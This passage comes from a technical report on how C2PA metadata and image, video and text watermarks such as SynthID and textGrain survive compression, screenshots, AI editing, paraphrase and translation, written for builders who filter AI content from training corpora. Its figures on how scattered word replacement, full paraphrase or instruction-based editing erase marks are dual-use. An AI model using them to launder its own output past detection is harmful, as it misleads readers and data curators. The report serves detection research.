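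OpenAI gives a similar reason for adding SynthID to its images. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI expands verification tools as AI slop blurs digital trust*, the company says the watermark can preserve a signal when file conversion, resizing or a screenshot destroys the metadata.

A corpus builder can use low-confidence results that a newsroom should not publish, because cropping or brightening an AI-generated picture does not change whether it should be filtered out. In most cases the builder would not need the stored manifest, since a readable watermark from an image generator shows that AI was involved.

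The manifest would help with one decision, whether to keep photographs that people have retouched with AI. Google's tools put the same kind of watermark on these as on fully generated images. The stored digitalSourceType value could distinguish the two, if the builder had access to the store.

A watermark that points to individual manifests may fail on some damaged copies where one that signals only AI involvement would still work, because longer payloads are harder to recover. An identification number for each of the 180 billion items that Google had marked by October would take 38 bits, even without the extra bits that help a decoder correct errors. A mark that signals only AI involvement needs no such number.

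Fingerprints avoid this problem because they add nothing to the picture, but they are difficult to use on a whole corpus. The checker has to compare each picture with every fingerprint in the database, and the risk of a false match grows with the database. With 180 billion stored fingerprints, a false positive rate of 0.1% would require the chance that two unrelated pictures match to be below one in 180 trillion. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review potential matches, which nobody can do for a billion pictures. Fingerprints also fail when someone puts a generated picture into a collage, because a match requires the two files to look alike as a whole.

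Young and colleagues leave open whether the manifest stores should be centralised or decentralised, and suggest giving access to trusted parties. A company that cleans training data for a competing model might not be considered trusted.

### What the law will require of platforms

Platforms could preserve far more metadata than they do. From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect provenance data in recognised formats, retain it as far as is technically feasible and let users inspect it. AI Frontiers describes the retention duty as a requirement not to strip the data.

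The duty to retain provenance data matters most for a training-data filter, and its effect will depend on how strictly California interprets it. Resizing a picture invalidates its original hash. A platform could still copy the old manifest into the resized file or sign a new one, but it might argue that doing this for every size is not feasible. It might also keep the manifest on its own servers and let users view the contents through a menu. A crawler that downloaded the picture from its URL would then get a file without a manifest.

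The rule covers provenance data that follows the widely adopted specifications of an established standards body. Young and colleagues expect this to include unsigned IPTC and EXIF data as well as C2PA manifests. They consider that a weakness, because anyone can alter unsigned metadata and platforms may then show users false information. Including unsigned data would still help a filter, since Meta's generator was marking its pictures with the unsigned IPTC field when Indicator tested it.

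From January 2027, California will also bar websites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering a system that does not put durable disclosures in its output. The rule could cover sites where people download open-weight models, but it would not stop someone who has already downloaded a model from turning off the marking.

Other jurisdictions put most of the burden on the companies that generate content, as Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission's election guidance names provenance as an important measure, but that is much vaguer than a rule against deleting metadata. China's regulation on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, forbids organisations and individuals to delete, alter or conceal the required labels. India's amended rules for online platforms,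 in force since February 2026, require large social platforms to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label the content. A platform could do all of that and still serve files without metadata.

Even strict enforcement in California would not preserve metadata in screenshots. It also would not restore the metadata that platforms have already removed from pictures, and crawlers will keep collecting those pictures as long as they stay online.

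## Do watermarks in images and video survive compression, screenshots and editing?

A watermark in the pixels survives most of the handling that destroys metadata. Resizing, recompressing or taking a screenshot preserves most of a picture's appearance, which includes the watermark, so a detector can usually still find it. AI editing tools often erase the watermark, although some add their own.

### Why a watermark fades gradually

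A simple watermark shows how the signal weakens. Suppose an encoder follows a secret pattern to make half of a picture's pixels one step brighter, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the other half one step darker. The decoder knows the pattern and subtracts the total brightness of the second half from that of the first. The two totals roughly cancel out in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one every small change pushes the difference in the same direction.

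If brightness varies independently from pixel to pixel, which is a simplification, the strength of the signal is

*z* = *a*√*N* / σ

Here *a* is the change to each pixel, *N* is the number of pixels and σ is the normal variation in brightness. The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the mark shifts the total. An operator who sets the threshold at 3.09 will wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a thousand.

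With *a* = 1 and σ = 40, cropping a 512 by 512 picture has these effects:

| Part of the picture that remains | Signal strength (*z*) | Share of marks detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 12.8 | Practically 100% |
| A quarter | 6.4 | 99.95% |
| A sixteenth | 3.2 | 54% |
| A sixty-fourth | 1.6 | 7% |

Each crop in the table halves the signal, but the detection rate barely changes until the signal gets close to the threshold. Compression reduces *a* instead of *N*. JPEG, for example, saves space by discarding faint detail, and a watermark is made of faint detail. If compression also halved *a* in the picture with a quarter of its area left, *z* would fall from 6.4 to 3.2 and the detector would miss almost half of the marks. A manifest doesn't weaken gradually like this, because a copy either contains it or doesn't.

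The simple scheme has a serious weakness. Rotating the picture by a few degrees moves the pixels out of line with the pattern, and the decoder finds nothing. Modern systems therefore use neural networks, which learn a mark that can withstand such changes. Gowal and colleagues describe the training of SynthID-Image as a search for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise

E[ ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1) ], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

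For each training picture *x*, the software picks a random distortion τ. The first term penalises the decoder for missing the mark in a distorted copy of a marked picture, and the second penalises it for reporting a mark in a distorted copy of an unmarked one. The constraint limits how different the marked picture may look from the original.

### DeepMind's laboratory tests

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research dataset. They applied 30 transformations at 512 by 512 pixels, including colour filters, noise, overlaid text and logos, and several changes at once. They chose changes that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app, and limited their strength so the picture stayed recognisable and of reasonable quality.

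The tests applied each transformation in two settings. The "random" setting used a strength chosen at random from a preset range, and the "worst" setting used the most severe value. "Worst-case" here means strong everyday distortion, not an attacker trying to defeat the detector. The overall worst-case figure is an average over all 30 transformations, so the easy ones raise it.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of the marks in the worst-case setting. The next best method, a research watermark from Meta called WAM, detected 83.37%. The results by type of transformation, with an older research watermark called StegaStamp for comparison, were:

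| Transformation, at its strongest setting | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 100.0% | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | 100.0% | 76.0% | About 15% |
| Several changes at once | 98.1% | 56.0% | About 27% |
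| All 30 transformations | 99.7% | 83.4% | About 67% |

Compression alone hardly affected any of the three. Spatial changes and combinations of changes caused most of the losses for WAM and StegaStamp. The combination row matters most for a training-data filter, because a picture on the web has often gone through several changes. SynthID-O lost only about 2% of its marks in that row.

DeepMind's tests probably favour SynthID-O. DeepMind chose the transformations and their strengths, and it trained SynthID-O on a wide range of distortions, while rival developers had trained their systems on different ones. The test images were also photographs, whereas many AI-generated images on the web are logos, drawings and flat illustrations. Gowal and colleagues warn that a watermark can be fragile in such images.

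Picture size made some difference, but SynthID-O's worst-case detection rate was still above 97% when Gowal and colleagues left the ImageNet pictures at their original sizes, which average 469 by 387 pixels.

The 136-bit payload that SynthID-O hides in each picture was more fragile than the mark itself. Under the strongest combined changes, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, so about 14 were wrong on average. These errors do not affect a filter, because SynthID scores the presence of a mark separately.

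### Copies from real platforms

Platforms process uploads with settings that outsiders don't know, and users may crop a picture or add a caption before posting it. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested pictures that had already been posted online. Ali, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, collected pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 image generator that people had posted on X between 21 and 28 April 2026. He ran 200 of them through OpenAI's verification page, along with 200 photographs from before 2015.

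OpenAI's page reported a SynthID watermark in 36 of the 200 generated pictures and in none of the photographs. It found no C2PA metadata in any of them, because X removes it on upload. The 36 watermarks are direct evidence that SynthID can survive upload to a platform that removes this metadata.

The 18% rate is a poor estimate of survival because OpenAI was only starting to use SynthID that week. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April had a detectable mark, but 36 of the 55 posted from that date on did (65%). With so few pictures, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 77% from sampling error alone.

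The survival rate on X was probably higher than 65%. Some people who posted after 25 April must have made their pictures earlier, before OpenAI switched the watermark on. Other pictures may not have come from OpenAI at all. Hive, a commercial detector that Ali also tested, flagged 168 of the 200 pictures as AI-generated and attributed at least 26 of those to other companies' generators. Hive may be wrong about some of them, but a picture from another company could not have had OpenAI's mark in the first place. Repeating the test on pictures from later in 2026 would remove the problem of pictures made before the watermark was switched on.

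*SpecGuard* (2025) reports tests of a different research watermark on pictures shared through X, Instagram and other platforms. The decoder recovered close to 99% of the hidden bits. The watermark's own developers ran these tests, and the result does not apply directly to SynthID, but it suggests that platform processing alone does little damage to a well-designed watermark.

OpenAI warns users that compression, cropping, noise, edits and format conversion can degrade a watermark, but doesn't say how often this happens or how severe the change has to be. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of deepfake faces, cites Han and colleagues as finding that even basic alterations weaken SynthID's signal. Both statements are compatible with DeepMind's results, because a weaker signal can still be well above the detection threshold, as in the cropping example.

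Each repost can damage an image further, but a second compression at the same size and quality changes much less than the first, which has already discarded most of the fine detail the second would remove. The smallest size and the heaviest compression along the way matter more than the number of reposts. A picture once saved as a thumbnail stays damaged even if a later user enlarges it.

### Screenshots, collages and small copies

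A screenshot resizes the image and adds a border that wasn't in the original, and posting it may add cropping and compression. SynthID-O's results for combined changes suggest that the watermark will usually remain detectable in a screenshot if the picture is a reasonable size. Photographing the screen is harsher because it also adds glare, perspective distortion and the screen's pixel grid.

A watermark is harder to detect when the generated picture is part of a larger image, such as a collage, a presentation slide or a screenshot of a web page, because the marked area may be small and the unmarked remainder dilutes the signal. WAM can mark and find separate areas of a picture. Gowal and colleagues list handling such "fractional" watermarks as future work for SynthID. A corpus builder also has to decide whether to discard a page of human work because it includes one small generated illustration.

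Image datasets create another problem because the tools that build them can shrink the pictures. With its default settings, *img2dataset* reduces a 1536 by 1024 picture to 256 by 171 pixels inside a white border, leaving one pixel for every 36 in the original. DeepMind built SynthID-O for 512 by 512 pictures, and Gowal and colleagues note that methods that work at larger sizes are at a slight disadvantage on smaller copies. TrustMark and several other research watermarks work at 256 by 256.

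Running the watermark decoder before shrinking the images avoids most of this loss, unless the crawler found only a thumbnail or someone else has already shrunk the images in the collection.

### Video

SynthID marks video frame by frame and puts a separate mark in the soundtrack, as Rijo explains. Gemini's verification tool can therefore find a watermark in the audio, for example between the tenth and twentieth seconds of a clip, but none in the frames. A filter could likewise catch a clip by its soundtrack alone, but only if the dataset includes sound.

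Platforms transcode each uploaded video into several versions. Video compression stores a few complete frames and describes the others mainly as changes from their neighbours, so it can discard much of the faint detail, especially in the smallest versions. DeepMind's 99.72% figure comes from still pictures, so it is weak evidence about heavily compressed video.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer videos because there are more marked frames to check. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300. A good detector has to combine the scores from many frames before it decides. If it flagged a clip whenever any single frame looked marked, a 0.1% false positive rate per frame would lead it to wrongly flag 26% of unmarked ten-second clips, assuming the frames were independent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames are so alike. Someone who extracts single frames from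 videos for an image dataset loses the advantage of having many frames to check.

### AI editing

Many people now change a picture by typing an instruction such as "make it evening" or "remove the car". This ordinary editing can damage a watermark far more than cropping on a phone does, and the person may not know the picture has one.

A watermark may not survive AI editing because the editor generates a new picture, using the original and the instruction as guides, so even the parts that look unchanged consist of new pixels. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (Li, Nian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no part of the earlier mark can be assumed to survive. It also criticises a common watermark test in which researchers regenerate one area of an image and paste it back into the marked original. The background in such a test keeps its mark automatically, which does not happen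 with a real editor's complete output.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, measured the loss. They took pictures with one of three research watermarks (VINE, TrustMark or SleeperMark) and edited them with FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor from Black Forest Labs that follows written instructions. All three marks could withstand JPEG compression and blurring before the edit. Afterwards, at a 1% false positive rate, the decoders found this many:

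| Pictures and typical edits | VINE | TrustMark | SleeperMark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedrooms, changed into another kind of scene | 23.9% | 16.1% | 17.8% |
| Churches, changed into another kind of scene | 42.2% | 41.7% | 33.9% |
| General photos, with a new style or lighting and small additions | 65.0% | 60.6% | 75.0% |

Even the milder edits in the last row destroyed a quarter to two fifths of the marks. Each figure comes from only 30 test pictures, so the differences between neighbouring numbers mean little, but the overall loss is far too large to be due to chance.

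A corpus filter would probably do worse than these figures. VINE and TrustMark hide 100 bits, and Wu and colleagues counted a mark as found if at least 63 bits matched the original message. If unmarked pictures produced random bits, keeping the false positive rate to 0.1% would require at least 66 matches. After the bedroom and church edits, only 57% to 69% of the bits matched on average, so a slightly higher threshold could miss many more marked pictures.

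How many marks survive depends heavily on the editing tool. Decoders found 95% to 100% of the marks after edits with DiffusionCLIP, an older tool that developers tune for one kind of change at a time, and 44% to 99% after edits with Eff-Diff, another tool of this kind. People who write instructions in ordinary language are more likely to use something like FLUX.1 Kontext, so its results better reflect current use.

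Better decoders are unlikely to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues retrained the VINE and TrustMark decoders on up to 3,200 edited bedroom pictures. The decoders memorised these pictures but learned nothing that carried over to new ones, where they found only 15% to 23% of the marks. This suggests that the edit had removed the information itself. If so, no future decoder can recover those marks, though a better one might still find marks that compression has only weakened.

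Training the editor to preserve the marks worked much better. Wu and colleagues did this with FLUX.1 Kontext, which still made nearly the same edits, and detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%. To check that the new editor wasn't adding a mark to every picture, they tested it on unmarked pictures, and about 99% stayed unmarked. When a picture contained a random message, that message could still be read after editing. The editor's developer needs a decoder for each watermark during training, and a company that keeps its decoder private may not want to share it.

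None of these tests used SynthID. Gowal and colleagues made it robust to weak regeneration, in which a neural network compresses a picture and reconstructs it, but an instruction-based edit changes the picture much more. VINE and TrustMark also survived compression and reconstruction almost perfectly, yet most of their marks disappeared when FLUX.1 Kontext turned a bedroom into something else. SynthID's resistance to reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that it would survive an edit.

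### The editor's own mark

A filter can still detect an image that has lost its original watermark if the editing tool adds a new one that the filter can read. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) reports that pictures edited with Nano-Banana, Google's image editor, have a SynthID watermark. Editing a photograph this way therefore adds a watermark even if it had none before.

The final share of marked pictures therefore depends on which tools people use. If *m* is the share of edits made with tools that add a readable mark, and *r* is the share of old marks that survive the other tools, then among edited pictures that were marked to begin with:

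share with a readable mark = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

If *m* were 70% and *r* were 40%, both invented figures, 82% of the edited pictures would still have a mark. If only 20% of edits used marking tools, the share would be 52%. The formula assumes that new marks are always readable, which may not be true. Li and colleagues note that a later watermark can suppress an earlier one, so a picture could lose a SynthID mark that the corpus builder can check and gain another company's mark that the builder has no way to check.

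An open-weight editing model running on someone's own computer may erase the original watermark without adding another, so the filter cannot distinguish the synthetic image from a photograph.

Conventional photo editors, by contrast, usually leave the watermark readable because they change the existing pixels. They can also attach new metadata. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a study using Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, found that marks persist through standard editorial work and can then contradict the metadata in the same file. A training-data filter can handle this conflict by discarding a picture if either its metadata or its watermark shows that AI generated it.

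### Lowering the threshold to catch faint marks

A corpus builder with access to a decoder's scores could detect some weakened marks by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, designed a watermark so that the owner of an image generator could keep its own pictures out of its next model's training data. They consider a false positive rate of up to about 1% acceptable for this purpose, ten times the rate in DeepMind's tests.

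Whether a looser detection threshold is worthwhile depends on how many pictures in the corpus are watermarked. Suppose 2 million out of 100 million pictures have a watermark, and raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases detection from 60% to 80%. The filter would catch 400,000 more watermarked pictures but also discard about 880,000 more unmarked ones. If 20 million pictures had a watermark, the same change would catch 4 million more and discard 720,000 more unmarked ones. The looser threshold therefore makes more sense as watermarked pictures become more common, but it doesn't help detect pictures whose watermark an AI editor has completely erased.

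## Do text watermarks survive copying, editing and translation?

A text watermark survives copying almost perfectly because it is in the words themselves. It weakens as people replace those words, and a full paraphrase or a translation usually destroys it. Detectors can miss even an intact watermark if the passage is short or fills only a small part of a long page.

### How a secret key leaves a pattern in the words

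A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that describes the weather as cold and something else. "Grey" and "overcast" would fit about equally well, so a random number normally decides between them.

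Watermarking software calculates that random number from a secret key:

1. It combines the key with the last few words of the text. Claude's watermark uses the last four, according to Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*.
2. A mathematical function turns the combination into a number for each candidate word. The same key and the same preceding words always give the same numbers, which look random to anyone without the key.
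3. The numbers tip the choice between plausible words.
4. To check a passage later, a detector with the key recalculates the number for each word and averages the results. Marked text scores higher than chance would allow.

SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, biases the choice of words with a tournament. In the simplest form, each candidate word has a 0 or a 1. The software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and picks the one with the higher number, breaking ties at random.

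Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance, and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. "Grey" is then chosen unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance rises to 75%. After other preceding words, the key favours "overcast" by the same amount, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time. This is why the watermark harms the writing so little. Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no significant difference.

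The winning words have slightly too many 1s. If the model gives one word a probability of *p* and a single alternative the rest, the winner's number is on average

1/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)/2

The average in unmarked text is 1/2. For "grey" and "overcast" the formula gives 0.625, and about 87 such choices would raise a passage's expected score to the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. If the model is 99% sure of a word, the formula gives 0.505, and reaching the same threshold takes about 55,000 choices. Real systems play several rounds for each word, which gets more signal from each choice, but a word the model is certain of still contributes nothing.

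OpenAI's textGrain addresses a different problem. In some older methods, the key completely determines the choice of word, which gives the strongest signal but means the same question always gets the same answer. Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, gives an example quoted in a Chinese newspaper report, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the software still makes a random draw after consulting the key.

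The designers measure how much the key restricts the model's choice of words using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88, so the key in Li's example removes about 12% of the entropy. textGrain lets its operator set this percentage as a budget. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the steps. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and fills a table with random numbers, one row for each block. The software picks a column and shifts probability towards the blocks with high numbers in that column until it reaches the budget. It then draws a word as usual.

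### Copying and web extraction

Neither method adds hidden characters or changes punctuation, so copying the words also copies the mark. Anthropic says that Claude's mark stays in text that people paste elsewhere. It would also survive printing, retyping and the web text extraction that destroys manifests.

Some clean-up steps can slightly damage a watermark. A detector works on tokens, which can include spaces, capital letters and punctuation marks. Replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones changes a few tokens and spoils a few scores. Converting a whole corpus to lower case would do far more harm. A builder can avoid both problems by running the detector on the extracted text before any such step.

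A watermark may also become uncheckable over time, even if the text is unchanged. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies change their keys and upgrade their models, but a detector needs the old key and the old way of splitting text into tokens. If the company has not kept both, a page watermarked in 2026 could be uncheckable in 2036.

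### How much text a detector needs

Rijo reports that in tests OpenAI published in October 2026, the textGrain detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Anyone filtering a training corpus would probably want a stricter threshold. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce detection to about 53% at 200 tokens and 81% at 400.

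Rival companies have run their own tests at 0.1%. Meta's *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested several watermarks on an open Alibaba model that answered everyday questions. Detectors found 89% of 200-token answers marked with either Meta's textGrain or SynthID-Text. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) reports 91% to 95% for its own watermark on 256-token outputs, ahead of both. Meta and Mistral each rank their own method first or joint first, so the order means little. The overall detection rate is more informative, with a good detector finding about nine in ten marked passages when they contain a few hundred words of fairly free prose. Models, settings and subjects differ between these tests, which may be why OpenAI's figures for psychology look weaker.

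Speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models, can weaken the watermark before the text leaves the company. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replaced tokens made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, and with most methods they lose the watermark or carry it under another key. Detection of 200-token answers fell from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text and to 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's own recipe for textGrain reached 84% but slowed generation by about 5%. Meta chose how to run its rivals' methods in these tests and had a faster solution of its own to promote. Whether detection falls this much in Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's products depends on how they serve their models.

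Subject matter also affects detection. OpenAI reported "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. Anthropic illustrates the reason with the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Once the model has written "Principia", only one next word is right, so the key can't affect the choice. Code has the same problem because most of it has to be exact, although comments leave some room. An encyclopedia entry full of names and dates is harder to watermark than an opinion column but easier than code.

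Light proofreading leaves very little mark for the same reason. When Claude corrects the grammar in an essay and returns the whole text, nearly all the words are the writer's, and Claude had no real choice about them. An essay of 1,000 tokens with 30 corrected would score almost the same as unmarked text. A filter would therefore keep most essays that Claude only corrected and remove mainly those it had rewritten sentence by sentence.

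Li told 樊 that the textGrain algorithm should work in any language, but that settings tuned on English cannot be used unchanged for Chinese, whose vocabulary and statistics differ. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Meta paper, tested its watermark on answers to 6,000 questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The detector found 63.3% of the marks at a 0.1% false positive rate. The answers averaged only about 150 tokens, which explains part of the shortfall. An English detection rate is likely to be too optimistic for a multilingual corpus until companies tune and test each language.

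### Editing

Phan and colleagues call detection on untouched output an upper bound, because people change text before they publish it. OpenAI measured one kind of change by replacing words with synonyms in 400-token passages:

| Words replaced with synonyms | Passages in which the detector found the mark |
| --- | --- |
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

A quarter of the words seems too small a change to remove most of the marks. The reason is the window of preceding words. When somebody changes a word, the detector calculates the wrong number for that word and also for the next few, because their numbers depended on it. With a window of *h* words and replacements scattered at random, the share of scores that remain intact is

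(1 − *q*)^(*h* + 1)

where *q* is the share of words replaced. For a four-word window like Claude's, 59% of the scores survive a 10% replacement and 24% survive a 25% replacement.

OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Under the bell-curve assumption, its detection rates imply that the average signal fell to about 73% of its original strength after the 10% replacement and about 37% after the 25% replacement, as expected if each new word spoiled about three scores. Using synonyms probably also weakened the signal, because a word with a good synonym is often one where the model had a real choice, and those words carry most of the mark.

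A watermark initially as strong as OpenAI's but with a four-word window would do worse. By the same arithmetic, its detector would find about 45% of passages after 10% of the text is replaced and 7% after 25%. Anthropic has published no such figures, saying only that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely and that replacing every word will.

Early work made editing look less damaging to watermarks. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, from 2023, divided the vocabulary into "green" words, which the software favoured, and "red" ones. It used a window of one word, so each change could spoil only two scores, and changing 200 words in a 1,000-word text could produce at most 400 red words. If every word started green and half the vocabulary was green, the remaining 600 green words would still put the score more than six standard deviations above chance. But real text never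 starts with every word green, because the model often has only one sensible option.

The pattern of editing matters as much as the amount. Suppose an editor rewrites 40 consecutive tokens of a 400-token passage. The change spoils those 40 scores and the next four, so 89% survive. If the editor instead scatters 40 changes through the passage, only about 59% survive. The hypothetical watermark above would be detected 84% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second. Writing a new introduction to a generated article and cutting the last paragraph therefore does little damage, but someone who goes through it line by line replacing words that sound artificial can erase the mark without meaning to.

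textGrain may be at a disadvantage in heavily edited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee considered a text of *n* tokens in which a share *n*^(−*p*) still carry the mark, and in which the model's doubt at each token (one minus the probability of its favourite) is *n*^(−*q*). As the text grows, any detector can succeed on textGrain only if *p* + *q* is below 1/2. For Gumbel-max, the older method in which the key settles the choice, the condition is that 2*p* + *q* is below 1, which is easier to meet whenever *q* is above zero.

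For example, if a text has 10,000 tokens and the model gives its most likely next token a probability of about 94% on average (*q* = 0.3), about 16% of the tokens would need to remain marked for detection under textGrain, against 4% under Gumbel-max. These figures are only rough at this length, because the theorems describe what happens as texts become infinitely long. The requirement is higher for textGrain because its table has a limited number of columns. More columns would make detection easier, although OpenAI would also need a better detector than the one it proposed, which adds up a score for each word.

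### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase changes both the words and their order, so few of the original windows remain. In a test reported in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), software paraphrased texts marked with SynthID-Text. Of the 59 texts in which the detector had found the mark beforehand, 58 lost it. Even before paraphrasing, the detector had found the mark in only about 20% of the texts, and it wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, so the test is weak evidence of how a strong mark in a long article would hold up. The paper also cites results from 2025 in which the detection rate for SynthID-Text was 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

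Other recent work also finds that paraphrasing weakens text watermarks. *VOW* (2026) compared several research watermarks, and its detectors could not reliably detect any of them after a large language model paraphrased the text. Swapping synonyms weakened the marks much less. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that paraphrasing and summarising lowered SynthID-Text scores, in a test with only five prompts.

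Watermarks can be easier to detect after paraphrasing or translation when the text is longer. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested a watermark for models that fill in words in any order. GPT-5 mini paraphrased the marked texts, and GPT-5 nano translated them into Chinese and back. Both made the watermark harder to detect, but less so in longer texts. This makes sense if a paraphrase leaves a few phrases intact, because a long document then keeps more of them. Short posts and reviews would gain little from this effect.

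In these tests, researchers rewrote the whole text with a single tool, usually a language model. On the web, some people post a model's answer unchanged and others rewrite it completely. How often text watermarks survive there depends on how many people do each, which none of these experiments measured.

Translation replaces every word, so the original mark is lost, but a translator such as Claude adds its own. Likewise, if someone asks Claude to reword a ChatGPT answer, the new text has Claude's mark whether or not the original was marked. Whether a filter can catch the text therefore depends on the last tool used, as it does with AI picture editors, and on whether the corpus builder can check that tool's mark.

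A translation by a model that watermarks its output carries that model's mark, which can help or mislead a filter. If Claude translates AI-generated English text into Portuguese, the result is still detectable as AI output. But Claude's Portuguese translation of a novelist's essay carries the same mark, although a person wrote the original. Some builders would want to drop machine translations anyway, since the wording is synthetic. Others, working on languages with little text online, might prefer to keep them, but the watermark doesn't show which translations began as human writing. If a translator or paraphrasing tool doesn't add a watermark, a filter has no mark to detect.

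### Marked passages inside longer pages

Many web pages mix generated and human text. A blogger may paste two paragraphs from a chatbot into a long post, and a forum thread may contain one generated answer among twenty. The unmarked words do not damage the marked ones, but they dilute them. Write *m* for the number of marked tokens, *n* for all the tokens on the page, and δ for the average strength of the mark in each marked token. The score, in standard deviations above chance, is

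*z* = δ*m* / √*n*

The marked tokens push up the total by δ*m*, while random variation grows with the square root of the total length. Suppose a 400-token passage alone gives *z* = 5, which makes δ equal to 0.25. Inside a 1,600-token page, the same passage gives 0.25 × 400 / 40 = 2.5. With bell-curve scores, detection falls as follows:

| Length of the page, with 400 marked tokens | *z* | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% |
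| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 tokens | 5.0 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 800 tokens | 3.5 | 89% | 67% |
| 1,600 tokens | 2.5 | 57% | 28% |
| 6,400 tokens | 1.25 | 14% | 3% |

So a strict filter would usually miss 300 words of unaltered AI text on a page of 1,200 words, even though it would almost always detect the same 300 words alone. Extraction software helps a little by removing menus and other boilerplate, which would otherwise add to *n*.

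A detector can do better by searching for the marked part of a document than by testing only the whole. In the TextSeal experiments, Sander and colleagues put a 400-token marked answer into Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document no longer detected the mark at a 1% significance level once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. Their detector, which also scored windows of various lengths, still found the answer easily in a 12,000-token document, where only 3.3% of the text was marked.

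Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm, so searching a page requires a stricter threshold for each window. The 1,600-token page in the table has seven 400-token windows if a new one starts every 200 tokens. Keeping the false positive rate for the whole page at 0.1% raises the threshold from 3.09 standard deviations to about 3.63. Even so, if one window fits the marked passage exactly, the detector finds it about 91% of the time, compared with 28% when it tests the whole page at once. In the worst alignment, a window contains 300 of the 400 marked tokens, and the rate is about 55%.

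Marked text is harder to detect when it is scattered. Sander and colleagues also split the 400 marked tokens among several places in an 8,000-token document. The windowed detector still worked with up to three fragments but weakened at five, when each had only about 80 tokens. A forum thread with many short generated replies has a similar structure.

Testing a page in windows also lets a builder remove only the generated paragraphs and keep the rest. Finding where those paragraphs begin and end is less certain than detecting a mark somewhere on the page, so a builder might cut a few human-written sentences on either side.

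The computing cost of detection is modest for a well-funded developer. Basic detection in Meta's tests took 0.007 milliseconds per token, or about 81 days on one chip for a trillion tokens. Meta's better detector uses a small language model to estimate where the writer had a choice of words, and gives those words more weight. This reduced the median probability of the score arising by chance from about one in 63,000 to one in 1.6 million. It took 0.115 milliseconds per token, or more than three and a half years on one chip for a trillion tokens, though the work is easy to divide among many chips.

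The way a corpus stores its text can undo these gains. Some collections cut documents into pieces too short to test reliably. If a builder splits the 400-token passage into four pieces of 100 tokens, each has *z* = 2.5, and the detector finds about 28% of them at a 0.1% false positive rate. If the collection records which page each piece came from, the builder can combine the scores to recover *z* = 5. If it has shuffled the pieces and discarded their page addresses, the builder can't do this, and most marked pieces will stay in the corpus.

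Scores can also be added up across pages. Phan and colleagues distinguish provenance for a single item from provenance for a collection, where many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Twenty-five pages from one website that each score *z* = 1 would be unremarkable separately, but together they give *z* = 5. The builder could then drop the site or examine it more closely. The calculation requires the pages to be independent, so passages that recur across the site should count only once. It works best on sites that publish a lot of text from the same marked model. If a site mixes human and generated articles, dropping it entirely would remove both.

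## What happens when people remove or forge marks on purpose?

Most marks disappear by accident, when a platform recompresses a picture or someone rewords a chatbot's answer. Some people launder AI work on purpose, removing or disguising its mark so that it passes as human. Few of them care about training data, but their work ends up in web crawls, where a filter can miss it. Forged marks cause the opposite error, because they make a filter drop human work.

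### Who hides AI origin, and why

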